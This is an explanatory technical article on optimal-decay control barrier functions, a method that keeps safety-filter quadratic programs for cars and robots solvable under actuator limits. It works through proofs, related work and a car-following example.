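# Optimal-decay control barrier functions: Koushil Sreenath's group on keeping safety controllers solvable under input limits

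## Control barrier functions and the conflict with input limits

A control barrier function (CBF) is used in control theory to keep a machine within a set of safe states. An engineer picks a function h of the machine's state that is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller then limits how fast h may fall. This limit tightens as h shrinks, and once h reaches zero it may not fall any further. For example, a car following another car may close the gap quickly from far behind but has to slow its approach as it gets near. Many times a second, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the input (such as a wheel force or motor torque) that obeys this limit and is otherwise as close as possible to the input the machine would have used without it.

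If the rule requires more force than the motors or brakes can supply, the optimisation problem has no solution and the controller has nothing to output. In *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) aimed to fix this by letting the controller rescale the rule at each instant through an extra variable called the decay multiplier.

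The paper's four authors, Jun Zeng, Bike Zhang, Zhongyu Li and Koushil Sreenath, are all in mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. Sreenath heads the group and had worked on barrier functions before, but the method is joint work and Zeng is the first author. Some of Sreenath's earlier work predates his time at Berkeley. *Koushil Sreenath*, a profile from the University of California research institute CITRIS, places him at Carnegie Mellon University from 2013 to 2017.

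### The safety condition

The theory covers systems of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where x is the state (positions, speeds and so on) and u is the input. The term f describes how the state drifts with no input, and g describes how the input pushes it. The input enters linearly, which will matter shortly. The safe set is the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. Its boundary is h(x) = 0 and its interior is h(x) > 0. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

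$$\dot{h} = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u,$$

where L_f h and L_g h (the Lie derivatives) are the gradient of h multiplied by f and by g. The first is the part of the change that the controller cannot influence; the second is its leverage.

Safety here means forward invariance: a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. For systems without inputs, Nagumo showed in the 1940s that this holds exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary. Some later versions for controlled systems demanded ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which is stricter than necessary, since it stops the machine from ever moving closer to the edge. The version now in use, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey with Sreenath as a co-author, asks for less:

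$$\text{at every state } x, \text{ some input } u \in U \text{ gives} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

U is the set of permitted inputs, and the decay function α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case, α(h) = ah for a constant a, so h falls no faster than exponentially, with h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at). The main theorem is that if h meets this condition and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then any Lipschitz continuous controller (roughly, one without jumps) that always picks an input satisfying the inequality keeps the system safe.

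The theorem assumes that every state has a permitted input satisfying the inequality, but it doesn't provide a way to ensure this. A designer who bases h on geometry, such as the distance to an obstacle, and adds the actuator limits afterwards has not checked the assumption. Zeng and colleagues define a CBF without reference to the input limits, which they add as a separate constraint, so a function can meet their definition and still require more braking than the brakes can deliver.

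### The two programs

Given a desired controller k(x), which may know nothing about safety, the CBF-QP finds the nearest input that satisfies the rule:

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)), \quad u \in U_{adm}(x).$$

When the input limits are linear, this optimization problem is a quadratic program (QP), with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Computers can solve QPs quickly enough to solve one at every control step. U_adm(x) is the set of inputs the actuators allow, which may depend on the state.

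A second program replaces the desired controller with a goal. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so that pushing V down drives the system towards the goal. The CLF-CBF-QP is

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}u^T H(x)u + p\,\delta^2$$

subject to

$$L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)\,u \le -\sigma(V(x)) + \delta,$$

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)), \qquad u \in U_{adm}(x).$$

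Here H(x) is a positive definite matrix that weights the inputs, and σ, like α, is an increasing function that starts at zero. The slack variable δ lets the controller fall short of its goal, with a penalty weighted by p. The safety constraint has no slack variable. With unlimited inputs it doesn't need one, because a single linear inequality always has a solution as long as the input has some effect on h. The last constraint, u ∈ U_adm(x), limits the inputs, so a solution is no longer guaranteed.

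### When the two sets of inputs do not meet

At a fixed state, the safety condition is one linear inequality in u, so the inputs that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The actuator limits typically form a convex polytope, such as an interval for a single wheel force or a rectangle for two independent motors. The program has a solution at that state (it is point-wise feasible) exactly when the half-space and the polytope overlap.

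To check for an overlap it is enough to look at the corners. Since ḣ is linear in u, it takes its largest value over the polytope at one of the vertices v_i, so if no vertex lies in the half-space, no other permitted input does either. Zeng and colleagues turn this into a test on the decay function:

$$\alpha(h(x)) \ge \min_i\left(-L_f h(x) - L_g h(x)\,v_i\right).$$

The right-hand side is the slowest rate of fall in h that the actuators can achieve. If it is zero or negative, some permitted input holds h steady or raises it, and every decay function satisfies the inequality. If it is positive, h falls whatever the controller does, and α(h) must be at least as large as that rate. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives a second threshold, above which the safety condition excludes none of the permitted inputs.

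So at any given state, the conflict arises because the decay function is too small. The paper also explains this geometrically. If the machine could reach any state in the next instant where h is at least as high as it is now, the program has a solution for every α. Conflict can arise only when all the states it could reach lie closer to the obstacle.

A large α is not necessarily the better design. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019), Xiao and Belta by contrast recommend scaling the decay functions down so that the constraint stays within the control limits. A small α makes a car start braking early and gently, so it may never reach a state where the constraint requires more braking than the car can produce. But if the car is already in such a state, a small α leaves the program without a solution.

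### A worked case: following a slower car

Zeng and colleagues test their method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car tries to hold a set speed but must keep its distance from a slower car ahead. Write v for the speed of the following car, D for the gap and F_r for the drag. The model treats the car as a point mass on a straight road:

$$\dot{v} = \frac{u - F_r(v)}{m}, \qquad \dot{D} = 16 - v, \qquad h = D - 1.8v.$$

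Most of this car-following example comes from *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* by Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017). They trace the factor 1.8 to the "half the speedometer" rule of thumb, under which the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. A negative h therefore means that the car is following too closely, not that it has crashed.

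| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass m | 1650 kg |
| Speed of the lead car | 16 m/s |
| Desired speed | 30 m/s |
| Drag F_r(v) | 0.1 + 5v + 0.25v² newtons |
| Wheel force u | between −0.25mg and 0.25mg, with g = 9.81 m/s² (about ±4047 newtons) |
| Decay function | α(h) = 0.5h |
| Control Lyapunov function | V = (v − 30)², with σ(V) = V |
| Penalty p | 1 |

The limit of a quarter of g in the 2017 paper is based on passenger comfort. Ames and colleagues note there that such limits are typically well below what the car can physically do. The program still enforces the limit as a hard constraint.

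The calculation that follows uses the 2021 paper's model and parameters but does not appear in the paper. Suppose the car is doing 32 m/s with h = 10, which means a gap of 67.6 metres. Differentiating h gives

$$\dot{h} = (16 - v) + 1.8\,\frac{F_r(v) - u}{m}.$$

The gap closes at 16 m/s, which contributes −16 to ḣ. Drag at the car's current speed is about 416 newtons and full braking adds 4047, which together slow the car at 2.70 m/s². Multiplied by 1.8, this deceleration adds 4.9 to ḣ, so ḣ is about −11.1 under full braking. The rule requires ḣ to be at least −α(10) = −5. No permitted force achieves this, because the car would need to brake with about 9670 newtons, or 0.6 g, which is more than twice the limit.

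The vertex test also shows that the program has no solution, and how far it is from having one. The polytope is an interval from full braking, which makes h fall at 11.1, to full throttle, which makes it fall at 20.0. The rule lets h fall no faster than α(h), which is only 5 here. At 32 m/s the program therefore has a solution only if 0.5h ≥ 11.1, which means h of at least about 22.3. Above h = 39.9 the rule allows every force, including full throttle. As h drops from 39.9 to about 22.3, the allowed range shrinks from the whole interval to full braking alone.

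A steeper decay function would make the program solvable at h = 10. With α(h) = 1.2h, the rule would require only ḣ ≥ −12, which full braking satisfies. A steeper function would not help on the boundary, where h = 0, because α(0) = 0 for every decay function. The rule there requires ḣ ≥ 0, but full braking at 32 m/s still leaves ḣ at −11.1. D − 1.8v is therefore not a CBF for a car with these brakes under the stricter definition in the 2019 survey.

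One response is to choose a different h. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues did this in 2017 by building barriers that account for the braking limit, so that from any state in the new, smaller safe set the car can brake hard enough to keep its distance. They left open how to compute such functions for general classes of systems. The 2019 survey describes a broader method, in which the designer fixes an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest safety margin the machine would have if it started the manoeuvre at x. Sometimes there is a formula for h, but otherwise the designer has to simulate the manoeuvre and approximate the gradient of h numerically, which Ames and colleagues say becomes computationally challenging as the dimension of the system grows.

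### Exponential and discrete-time barrier functions

The first of two earlier strands of Sreenath's work extended CBFs to constraints that the input affects only indirectly. In the cruise-control model, h contains the speed, so the wheel force u appears in its first derivative. If the designer required only a fixed minimum gap, h = D − d, the first derivative would be 16 − v, and the safety condition would not depend on u. The relative degree of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the input appears, which is two for the fixed gap. Constraints on a robot's position also usually have relative degree two, since motors act on acceleration.

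Quan Nguyen and Sreenath introduced exponential CBFs in 2016 to handle such constraints. For relative degree r, the condition bounds the r-th derivative of h by a weighted sum of h and its lower derivatives:

$$h^{(r)} \ge -K_\alpha \left[h,\ \dot{h},\ \ldots,\ h^{(r-1)}\right]^T.$$

For r = 2 this reads

$$\ddot{h} + (p_1 + p_2)\,\dot{h} + p_1 p_2\,h \ge 0,$$

with p₁ and p₂ positive. It works in two layers. The condition keeps the quantity ḣ + p₁h from going negative, and that in turn keeps h from going negative, provided both are non-negative at the start. The designer picks the rates by pole placement, a standard technique for linear systems, with the starting state setting a minimum for p₁. Nguyen, Hereid and colleagues (2016), in *3D Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method in simulation to DURUS, a humanoid robot with 23 degrees of freedom,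 which walked at 0.6 m/s while the constraints steered each foot onto a small foothold.

The second strand deals with systems that move in steps, such as a walking robot modelled from one footfall to the next. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over to discrete time, where there is no derivative to bound. The condition compares successive values instead:

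$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin, so after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value. The optimisation problem is harder because h at the next state is generally not linear in the input. The program is therefore nonlinear, though under certain conditions it reduces to a quadratic program with quadratic constraints. Agrawal and Sreenath used it to steer a two-legged robot among moving obstacles.

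Neither extension removes the conflict with input limits. For the same car at 32 m/s, with a fixed minimum gap, 50 metres to spare and p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, the exponential condition requires a deceleration of 3.5 m/s², but the car can manage only 2.70. (This too is a calculation from the model, not a published result.) Full braking would still slow the car to the lead car's speed using about 48 of the 50 metres, so the program has no solution even though a safe action exists. The earlier case recurs almost unchanged in discrete time. From h = 10, full braking for a tenth of a second leaves h near 8.9, while a rule with γ = 0.05 requires at least 9.5. Zeng and colleagues list the 2017 discrete-time paper among the works that included input limits without dealing with this conflict.

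Sreenath's group had encountered this problem before, in the stepping-stones paper, where Nguyen and colleagues warn that their program could become infeasible "under certain aggressive cases", when the motors saturate. To enlarge the region where the program has a solution, they propose letting it adjust one of the two decay rates as it runs, with a penalty for deviating from the designer's preferred value. They state no theorem about how large that region becomes. Their safety argument assumes that the rate never exceeds some ceiling, but the program as printed sets only a lower limit of zero.

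## The optimal-decay program and the proof that it has a solution inside the safe set

Inside the safe set, an engineer could avoid the conflict by tuning α by hand until it is large enough wherever the machine goes, but Zeng and colleagues point out that this gets harder as the dynamics get more complicated. Tuning is also limited because α depends only on h, and two states with the same h can need very different rates. For example, at h = 10, a car going 20 m/s can raise h by braking hard, but at 32 m/s it cannot stop h from falling at a rate of 11.1. The optimal-decay method keeps the designer's α and multiplies it by a number ω, the decay multiplier, which the program chooses at every state together with the input.

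The optimal-decay CBF-QP is

$$\min_{u,\,\omega}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - k(x)\|^2 + p_\omega(\omega - \omega_0)^2$$

subject to

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\omega\,\alpha(h(x)), \qquad u \in U_{adm}(x).$$

Here ω₀ is the preferred value of ω, typically 1, and p_ω > 0 is the penalty for departing from it. The version with a goal, the optimal-decay CLF-CBF-QP, is

$$\min_{u,\,\delta,\,\omega}\ \tfrac{1}{2}u^T H(x)u + p\,\delta^2 + p_\omega(\omega - \omega_0)^2$$

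subject to

$$L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)\,u \le -\sigma(V(x)) + \delta,$$

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\omega\,\alpha(h(x)), \qquad u \in U_{adm}(x).$$

At a fixed state, α(h(x)) is a constant, so the new safety condition is linear in u and ω together. If the input limits are also linear, both programs are still quadratic programs, with one more variable than before.

### Theorem 1

The paper's only theorem is that if the set of permitted inputs U_adm(x) is convex, each program has exactly one solution at every state with h(x) > 0.

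The proof starts with a candidate that satisfies all the constraints. Any input the actuators allow can be part of this candidate. The input makes h change at some rate ḣ. Since h is positive, so is α(h), and the safety condition holds for every ω ≥ −ḣ/α(h). In the program with a goal, a large enough δ satisfies the Lyapunov constraint in the same way. For the car at 32 m/s with h = 10, where the original program had no solution, any ω of at least 11.1/5, or about 2.2, lets full braking satisfy the safety condition.

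Two different candidates cannot both be best. The constraints are convex, so the midpoint between any two candidates is also a candidate. The cost is strictly convex, so if two different candidates had the same cost, their midpoint would have a lower cost.

The proof also needs a best candidate to exist, which depends on two assumptions the paper doesn't state. U_adm(x) must contain at least one input, and it must be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. If the brakes could deliver any force below 4047 newtons but not 4047 itself, there could be an endless series of slightly better candidates and no best one. A closed set prevents this because the cost grows without limit as any of the variables does, so the minimum is at a finite point in the set. Real actuator limits normally meet both assumptions. Unlike the vertex test, this argument does not require the set to be a polytope.

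The proof assumes nothing about the machine, not even that h is a CBF or that the input affects h. For a car with no brakes or engine, whose only permitted force is zero, the program would still have a solution at every state with h > 0, and ω would rise as the car approached the one in front. Point-wise feasibility is therefore much weaker than safety. The first step of the proof also fails on the boundary, where α(h) = 0 and ω has no effect on the constraint.

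That independence from the machine is useful in some cases, because a program can lack a solution even when the actuators are unlimited. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, consider an object on a line that a force of any size can push, and that must stay within distance 1 of the origin. Write z for its position. The force acts on acceleration, so they build h from the margin 1 − z² and its rate of change, much as an exponential CBF does:

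$$h = -2z\dot{z} + 2(1 - z^2), \qquad \alpha(h) = 2h.$$

At the origin, ḣ equals −2ż² regardless of the force applied, and h is 2 at every speed. The ordinary rule there requires −2ż² ≥ −4, so the program has no solution when the object passes through the origin faster than about 1.4. A steeper α would raise this limit but could not remove it. With the multiplier, the condition becomes ż² ≤ 2ω, which a large enough ω always satisfies.

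### Why ω multiplies α

The usual way to soften a constraint is to add a slack variable, as the CLF-CBF-QP does for its goal. The safety condition would then be ḣ ≥ −α(h) − s, with a penalty on s. This program has a solution even on the boundary, but it may let h fall at rate s, which takes the state out of the safe set. With a multiplier ω, the condition at h = 0 is ḣ ≥ 0 for every ω, so no choice of ω lets the state leave the safe set.

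Strictly inside the safe set, the two forms differ only in how they price the relaxation. Raising ω above ω₀ loosens the condition by s = (ω − ω₀)α(h), so the penalty can be written as

$$p_\omega(\omega - \omega_0)^2 = \frac{p_\omega\, s^2}{\alpha(h)^2}.$$

The optimal-decay program therefore behaves like a slack program in which the penalty for the same amount of slack grows as h approaches zero. For full braking to satisfy the constraint when the car is at 32 m/s, ω must be 2.2 at h = 10 and about 223 at h = 0.1. With ω₀ = 1, the penalty at h = 0.1 is more than 30,000 times the penalty at h = 10. But the program has no upper limit on ω, so it will use a huge value if no smaller one gives a solution.

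### The preferred value and the penalty

While h is positive, the optimal ω is never below ω₀. If it were, raising ω to ω₀ and keeping the same input would loosen the safety condition, so the input would still satisfy it. The penalty on ω would also drop to zero, so the smaller ω could not have been optimal.

This conflicts with how Zeng and colleagues interpret negative values of ω. They remark that ω need not be positive, and that a negative optimum means h is increasing and the system is moving further from the obstacles. Inside the safe set, ω can be negative only if the designer sets ω₀ below zero. With ω₀ = 1, for example, a car dropping back from the one in front has ω = 1.

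ω can become negative once h is below zero, but there a negative value allows h to fall further. If α extends to negative h, as it does in the paper, α(h) is then negative, and the condition with ω = 1 requires h to rise at a rate of at least |α(h)|. When the actuators can't achieve that rate, the program lowers ω, below zero if necessary. The theorem's argument still gives a solution here, as Zeng and colleagues note, but they set the case aside because the system is already unsafe. Ong and colleagues add the constraint ω ≥ ω₀ to the program. This has no effect where h is positive, and outside the safe set it stops the program from weakening the requirement that h recover.

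As p_ω grows without bound with ω₀ = 1, the original controller returns wherever it has a solution. At such a state, the original solution together with ω = 1 is a candidate whose cost doesn't depend on p_ω, so any fixed departure from 1 eventually costs more than it saves. Where the original program has no solution, ω approaches the smallest value that admits some permitted input:

$$\omega_{\min}(x) = \inf_{u \in U_{adm}(x)} \frac{L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u}{-\alpha(h(x))}.$$

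The paper has a supremum here instead of an infimum, which must be a mistake. The denominator is negative, so the input with the largest ḣ gives the smallest ratio. For the car at h = 10, the infimum is 2.2, reached at full braking, while the supremum is 4.0, the value at which even full throttle would satisfy the rule.

With a finite p_ω, the program trades a change of input against a looser rule, and it does this whether or not the actuators could have satisfied the original rule. Ong and colleagues derive an explicit solution for unlimited inputs that makes the trade visible. Suppose the desired input k(x) falls short of the safety condition at ω = ω₀ by some amount. Translated to the cost in the 2021 paper, their solution has the increase in ω cover this fraction of the shortfall:

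$$\frac{\alpha(h)^2}{\alpha(h)^2 + 2p_\omega\|L_g h\|^2}.$$

The change of input covers the rest. The fraction is positive whenever h is positive, so when the desired input breaks the rule, the program always loses some safety margin that the original CBF-QP would have kept. The fraction shrinks as p_ω grows, and also as h approaches zero, provided the input still affects h.

The table below applies the optimal-decay CBF-QP to the car at 32 m/s, with ω₀ = 1. The desired controller holds the current speed, which takes 416 newtons of driving force. The figures are calculated from the paper's car model and do not appear in the paper.

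| Program | Force at h = 10 | ω at h = 10 | Force at h = 30 | ω at h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBF-QP | no solution | – | 501 N braking | – |
| Optimal-decay, p_ω = 10⁹ | 4047 N braking | 2.23 | 421 N braking | 1.01 |
| Optimal-decay, p_ω = 10⁷ | 4047 N braking | 2.23 | 328 N driving | 1.06 |
| Optimal-decay, p_ω = 10⁶ | 460 N braking | 3.01 | 407 N driving | 1.07 |

The optimal-decay program can restore a solution without making the controller do all it can to stay safe. At h = 30, the original rule requires only about an eighth of the available braking, so it does not conflict with the braking limit. Yet with p_ω = 10⁷, the controller keeps the engine pulling and covers most of the shortfall by raising ω to 1.06. At h = 10, where the rule and the limit do conflict, the controller with p_ω = 10⁶ uses only about a ninth of the available braking.

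The effect of a given p_ω depends on the units and weights in the rest of the cost. With force in kilonewtons, a penalty of 10 would have the same effect as 10⁷ with force in newtons. A good value for the CBF-QP therefore may not suit the CLF-CBF-QP, whose cost weights the input by H(x). Zeng and colleagues advise a larger p_ω or a smaller ω₀ to make h fall more slowly. A smaller ω₀ is equivalent to a smaller α, so it makes conflicts with the preferred rule more common.

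### Where the idea came from

Garg, Arabi and Panagou had used the multiplier before 2021, in a program with input limits in *Prescribed-time control under spatiotemporal and input constraints* (2019). They wanted a system to reach a goal set within a prescribed time without leaving the safe set. With their sign convention reversed so that h is positive on the safe side, their safety condition is ḣ ≥ −δ₂h, where the program chooses δ₂. This is the optimal-decay condition with α(h) = h. As in Theorem 1, they prove that the program has a solution by taking any permitted input and setting δ₂ so that the condition holds with equality. On the boundary, they assume that a suitable input exists. The first version they posted, in June 2019, already contains both the multiplier and the proof.

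That first version does not penalise δ₂, so the program can raise it freely, and the safety condition excludes no permitted input until the system reaches the boundary. A later version of the paper adds a quadratic penalty centred on zero, which favours holding h steady over letting it fall. Zeng and colleagues centre their penalty on ω₀ instead, so that the designer's original rule can serve as the default.

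An even closer match appears in a Caltech thesis from April 2020. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, gives a "relaxed safety filter" that handles several barrier functions h_i at once:

$$\min_{u,\,\alpha_i}\ \|u_{des} - u\|^2 + M\sum_i(\alpha_{des,i} - \alpha_i)^2$$

subject to

$$\dot{h}_i \ge -\alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{des,i}, \qquad u \in U.$$

The coefficients α_i are now decision variables, α_des,i are their preferred values, and M is a large penalty. With a single barrier function and a linear α, this is the optimal-decay CBF-QP with its weights rescaled. The argument given above for ω₀ shows that the extra constraint on α_i makes no difference inside the safe set. Gurriet introduced the relaxation to spare designers from choosing the coefficients carefully. He assumed from the start that the safe set is control invariant, meaning that some permitted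 input can always keep the system in it. Much of the same chapter is about computing such sets.

Ong and colleagues credit the idea to *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* (2020), a journal article by Gurriet and five co-authors. They say that, to their knowledge, it was the first to state explicitly that the CBF-QP can optimise this coefficient, but that it establishes no properties of the resulting controller. The June 2019 paper by Garg and colleagues is earlier, however, and proves that its program has a solution. Zeng and colleagues cite neither Garg nor Gurriet. They contributed the analysis of when and why the conflict arises, the proof that the solution is unique, the account of how ω₀ and p_ω shape the controller, and the name "optimal-decay". Ong and colleagues describe Zeng and colleagues' 2021 paper as the most in-depth study of the technique before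 their own.

In the same year, Castañeda, Choi, Zhang, Tomlin and Sreenath published another paper on point-wise feasibility, but there the conflict comes from an inaccurate model. Their controller learns the model's error from data and tightens the safety condition to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Part of that allowance grows with the input. If the effect of the input is uncertain enough, a larger input increases the allowance more than it improves safety, and the program can have no solution even with unlimited actuators. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist, rather than relaxing the safety condition. These conditions are relevant to what data an engineer has to collect.

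## Proofs about staying safe over time, and the conditions they need

Theorem 1 guarantees that the program has a solution at each state where h is positive, but a working controller needs persistent feasibility, which means that the program must have a solution and the state must stay safe along the whole trajectory. Zeng and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't guarantee this, because changing ω cannot relax the constraint at h = 0, where the input limits may rule out every input that keeps h from falling.

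The paper's car model contains such states. (The paper does not include this section's calculations from that model.) At 30 m/s with a gap of 54 metres, h is zero. Drag and full braking together slow the car at 2.68 m/s², which adds 4.8 to ḣ, but the closing gap contributes −14. So ḣ is about −9.2 at best, which no value of ω permits when h is zero. Holding h at zero would take about 12,460 newtons of braking, roughly three times the limit. By the same calculation, the car can hold h at zero only up to about 20.6 m/s.

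### States that full braking cannot save

It can be too late to keep a car in the safe set well before it reaches the boundary. Full braking gives the highest possible h at every later moment, because it lowers the required gap as fast as possible and loses as little of the actual gap as possible. A controller can therefore keep the car in the safe set exactly when h never goes negative during full braking down to 20.6 m/s.

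| Speed | Smallest h at which the original program has a solution | Smallest h from which full braking keeps the car in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m/s | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 28 m/s | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| 30 m/s | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| 32 m/s | 22.3 | 23.8 |

At 28 m/s with h = 12, the optimal-decay program helps, because the original program has no solution even though braking would keep the car safe. At 28 m/s with h = 5, the optimal-decay program still returns an input, but the car will leave the safe set anyway. The same is true of the earlier example, 32 m/s with h = 10, where h reaches zero after about a second of full braking. The car doesn't crash in that example, but when it has slowed to the lead car's speed it is about 19 metres behind, and the rule requires 28.8. At 32 m/s with h = 23, even the original program has a solution, although no controller can keep the car in the safe set from that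 state.

Zeng and colleagues add that their program is persistently feasible if the car starts in an invariant subset of the safe set. This is right only if the subset is invariant under the optimal-decay controller itself. Control invariance isn't enough, because the program has no term that keeps the state inside the subset. For example, the controller from the earlier table with a target speed of 32 m/s and p_ω = 10⁷ barely slows the car when started at h = 30, where full braking would still keep it safe. In less than half a second, h falls too low for braking to prevent a violation. They note that the invariant set depends on ω₀ and p_ω, and one of their simulated runs becomes unsafe when p_ω is lowered. Computing the set is usually intractable for nonlinear systems, and they leave that problem aside.

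### Nagumo's condition under input limits

The missing requirement is Nagumo's condition, applied to a system with limited inputs:

$$\text{whenever } h(x) = 0, \text{ some } u \in U \text{ gives} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge 0.$$

No controller can keep the system in the safe set unless this condition holds. When it does, the optimal-decay program has a solution on the boundary as well as inside. A safety proof also requires the input to vary smoothly enough with the state. Suppose a controller makes h follow ḣ = −√|h|. At h = 0 the rate is zero, as Nagumo's condition requires. But starting from h = 1, h reaches zero after two seconds, and the equation then allows it either to stay there or to keep falling. Safety proofs rule this out by establishing that the closed-loop system has only one solution from each starting state, usually by showing that the controller is Lipschitz continuous.

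With α(h) = h, that bad controller corresponds to ω = 1/√h, which grows without bound near the boundary. If ω never exceeds some constant W, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−Wt), and h stays positive. A run that starts strictly inside the safe set can therefore reach the boundary only if ω first grows without bound, so a fast-growing ω is a useful warning sign.

*Fixed-time control under spatiotemporal and input constraints* (2019) is the later version of Garg, Arabi and Panagou's paper on the multiplier. They rely on Nagumo's condition, with limits on each component of the input, for a solution to exist on the boundary of the safe set. They then prove that the input varies continuously inside the set and that the system stays safe.

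The continuity proof also assumes strict complementary slackness, meaning that each constraint either has room to spare or affects the solution. Taken literally, this excludes the moment when a constraint starts to affect the solution, and a controller that begins braking as h shrinks has to pass through such a moment. The assumption is probably unnecessary, because Garg and colleagues also show that the active constraints are linearly independent inside the safe set, and together with a strictly convex cost that should be enough for continuity.

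A more serious weakness is that the continuity result does not cover the boundary, where the safety proof applies Nagumo's theorem. One corollary avoids this by assuming that the multiplier stays bounded throughout the interior. By the argument above, the state then never reaches the boundary, but the bound still has to be checked.

Their main assumption is also hard to meet. Garg and colleagues test the controller on a car with the same quarter-g limit and the same kind of headway rule, following a lead car that starts at 10 m/s. At high speeds on the boundary, the following car cannot brake hard enough to satisfy Nagumo's condition, for the same reason as in the 30 m/s example. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the simulated cars stay safe.

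### A boundary test for unlimited inputs

Ong and colleagues replace the assumption with a test that a designer can apply to h. With unlimited inputs, h is valid for the optimal-decay method exactly when

$$h(x) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ L_g h(x) = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad L_f h(x) > 0.$$

The optimal-decay test applies only at the boundary of the safe set and works with any α. It requires h to be rising on its own at any boundary state where the input has no effect on h. At other boundary states, a large enough input can make h rise. The test for an ordinary CBF covers every state in the safe set where the input has no effect, and it requires L_f h > −α(h) there, so the designer also has to find a suitable α.

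If h passes the test, the program has a solution everywhere in the safe set, including the boundary. The controller is also locally Lipschitz, provided that α, the gradient of h and the desired controller are. The explicit solution shows why. It divides by a sum of terms in ‖L_g h‖² and α(h)², which is zero only at boundary states where the input has no effect on h. The test ensures that h is rising at those states, so there and nearby the controller uses the desired input unchanged, without dividing. Forward invariance follows from Nagumo's theorem.

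Ong and colleagues add the constraint ω ≥ ω₀ to the program. When ω₀ is positive, this constraint also ensures that a system starting slightly outside the safe set converges back to it, provided that the set is closed and bounded and the input affects h throughout a region around it.

These results assume unlimited inputs, which Ong and colleagues name as their main limitation. This matters a great deal because the method was meant to keep controllers solvable under input limits. In the car model, L_g h = −1.8/m at every state, so h = D − 1.8v passes the boundary test and all the theorems apply, but they apply to a car that can brake with 12,460 newtons at 30 m/s. With such brakes, the original CBF-QP always has a solution too, and the conflict that led Zeng and his co-authors to the multiplier never comes up. For a car with limited brakes, the boundary test doesn't show whether the required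 force is available.

### Where the input loses its effect

What the 2025 theorems do settle is the other kind of conflict, in which the program lacks a solution even with unlimited inputs. Their example is the object on a line from the previous section, with position z and margin ψ = 1 − z². Its h is a case of the high-order CBF, which generalises the exponential CBF by allowing nonlinear decay functions at each layer:

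$$h = \dot{\psi} + \alpha_1(\psi).$$

No fixed α works at z = 0, where the force has no effect on ḣ. The boundary test is still easy to pass, because these are the only such states and h = α₁(1) > 0 there, which puts them well inside the safe set.

The difference affects the forces near the centre. With the example's decay functions, α₁(s) = α(s) = 2s, and an object of unit mass moving right at speed 1.5, the ordinary rule requires a forward push of at least 244 at z = −0.001 and a backward push of at least 256 at z = 0.001. (These figures come from the example's equations and are not in the paper.) The optimal-decay program with Ong and colleagues' weights raises ω to about 1.12 and applies almost no force, so the object coasts through the centre, where it is in no danger.

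Even with the multiplier, h has to be constructed this way. If the boundary test is applied directly to ψ, or to a fixed minimum gap between two cars, it fails unless the system would stay safe without any control, because the input doesn't affect the first derivative.

### Matrix constraints

Some safety requirements involve a symmetric matrix H(x) whose eigenvalues must all stay non-negative. One example is keeping a robot arm away from singular positions, such as fully straight or fully folded, in which its hand cannot move in some direction. The natural extension of optimal decay is to require that Ḣ + ωα(H) have no negative eigenvalues, where α acts on each eigenvalue of H. Gessow, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, show that this rejects some safe inputs. Suppose that

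$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \dot{H} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & b \\ b & c \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \lambda > 0,\ b \ne 0.$$

The zero eigenvalue is not falling, because the top-left entry of Ḣ is zero, so Nagumo's condition allows this input. But ω changes only the bottom-right entry. The determinant of Ḣ + ωα(H) is −b² whatever ω is, and a negative determinant means a negative eigenvalue. Gessow and colleagues replace ω with a matrix Ω, and the condition becomes that

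$$\dot{H} + \Omega^T\alpha(H) + \alpha(H)\,\Omega$$

has no negative eigenvalues. Setting the bottom-left entry of Ω to −b/α(λ) cancels b. They prove that at the boundary some Ω accepts an input exactly when that input meets the matrix version of Nagumo's condition. If at every boundary state some input strictly raises all the zero eigenvalues, the resulting controller is continuous and keeps the system safe. These results, too, are for unlimited inputs.

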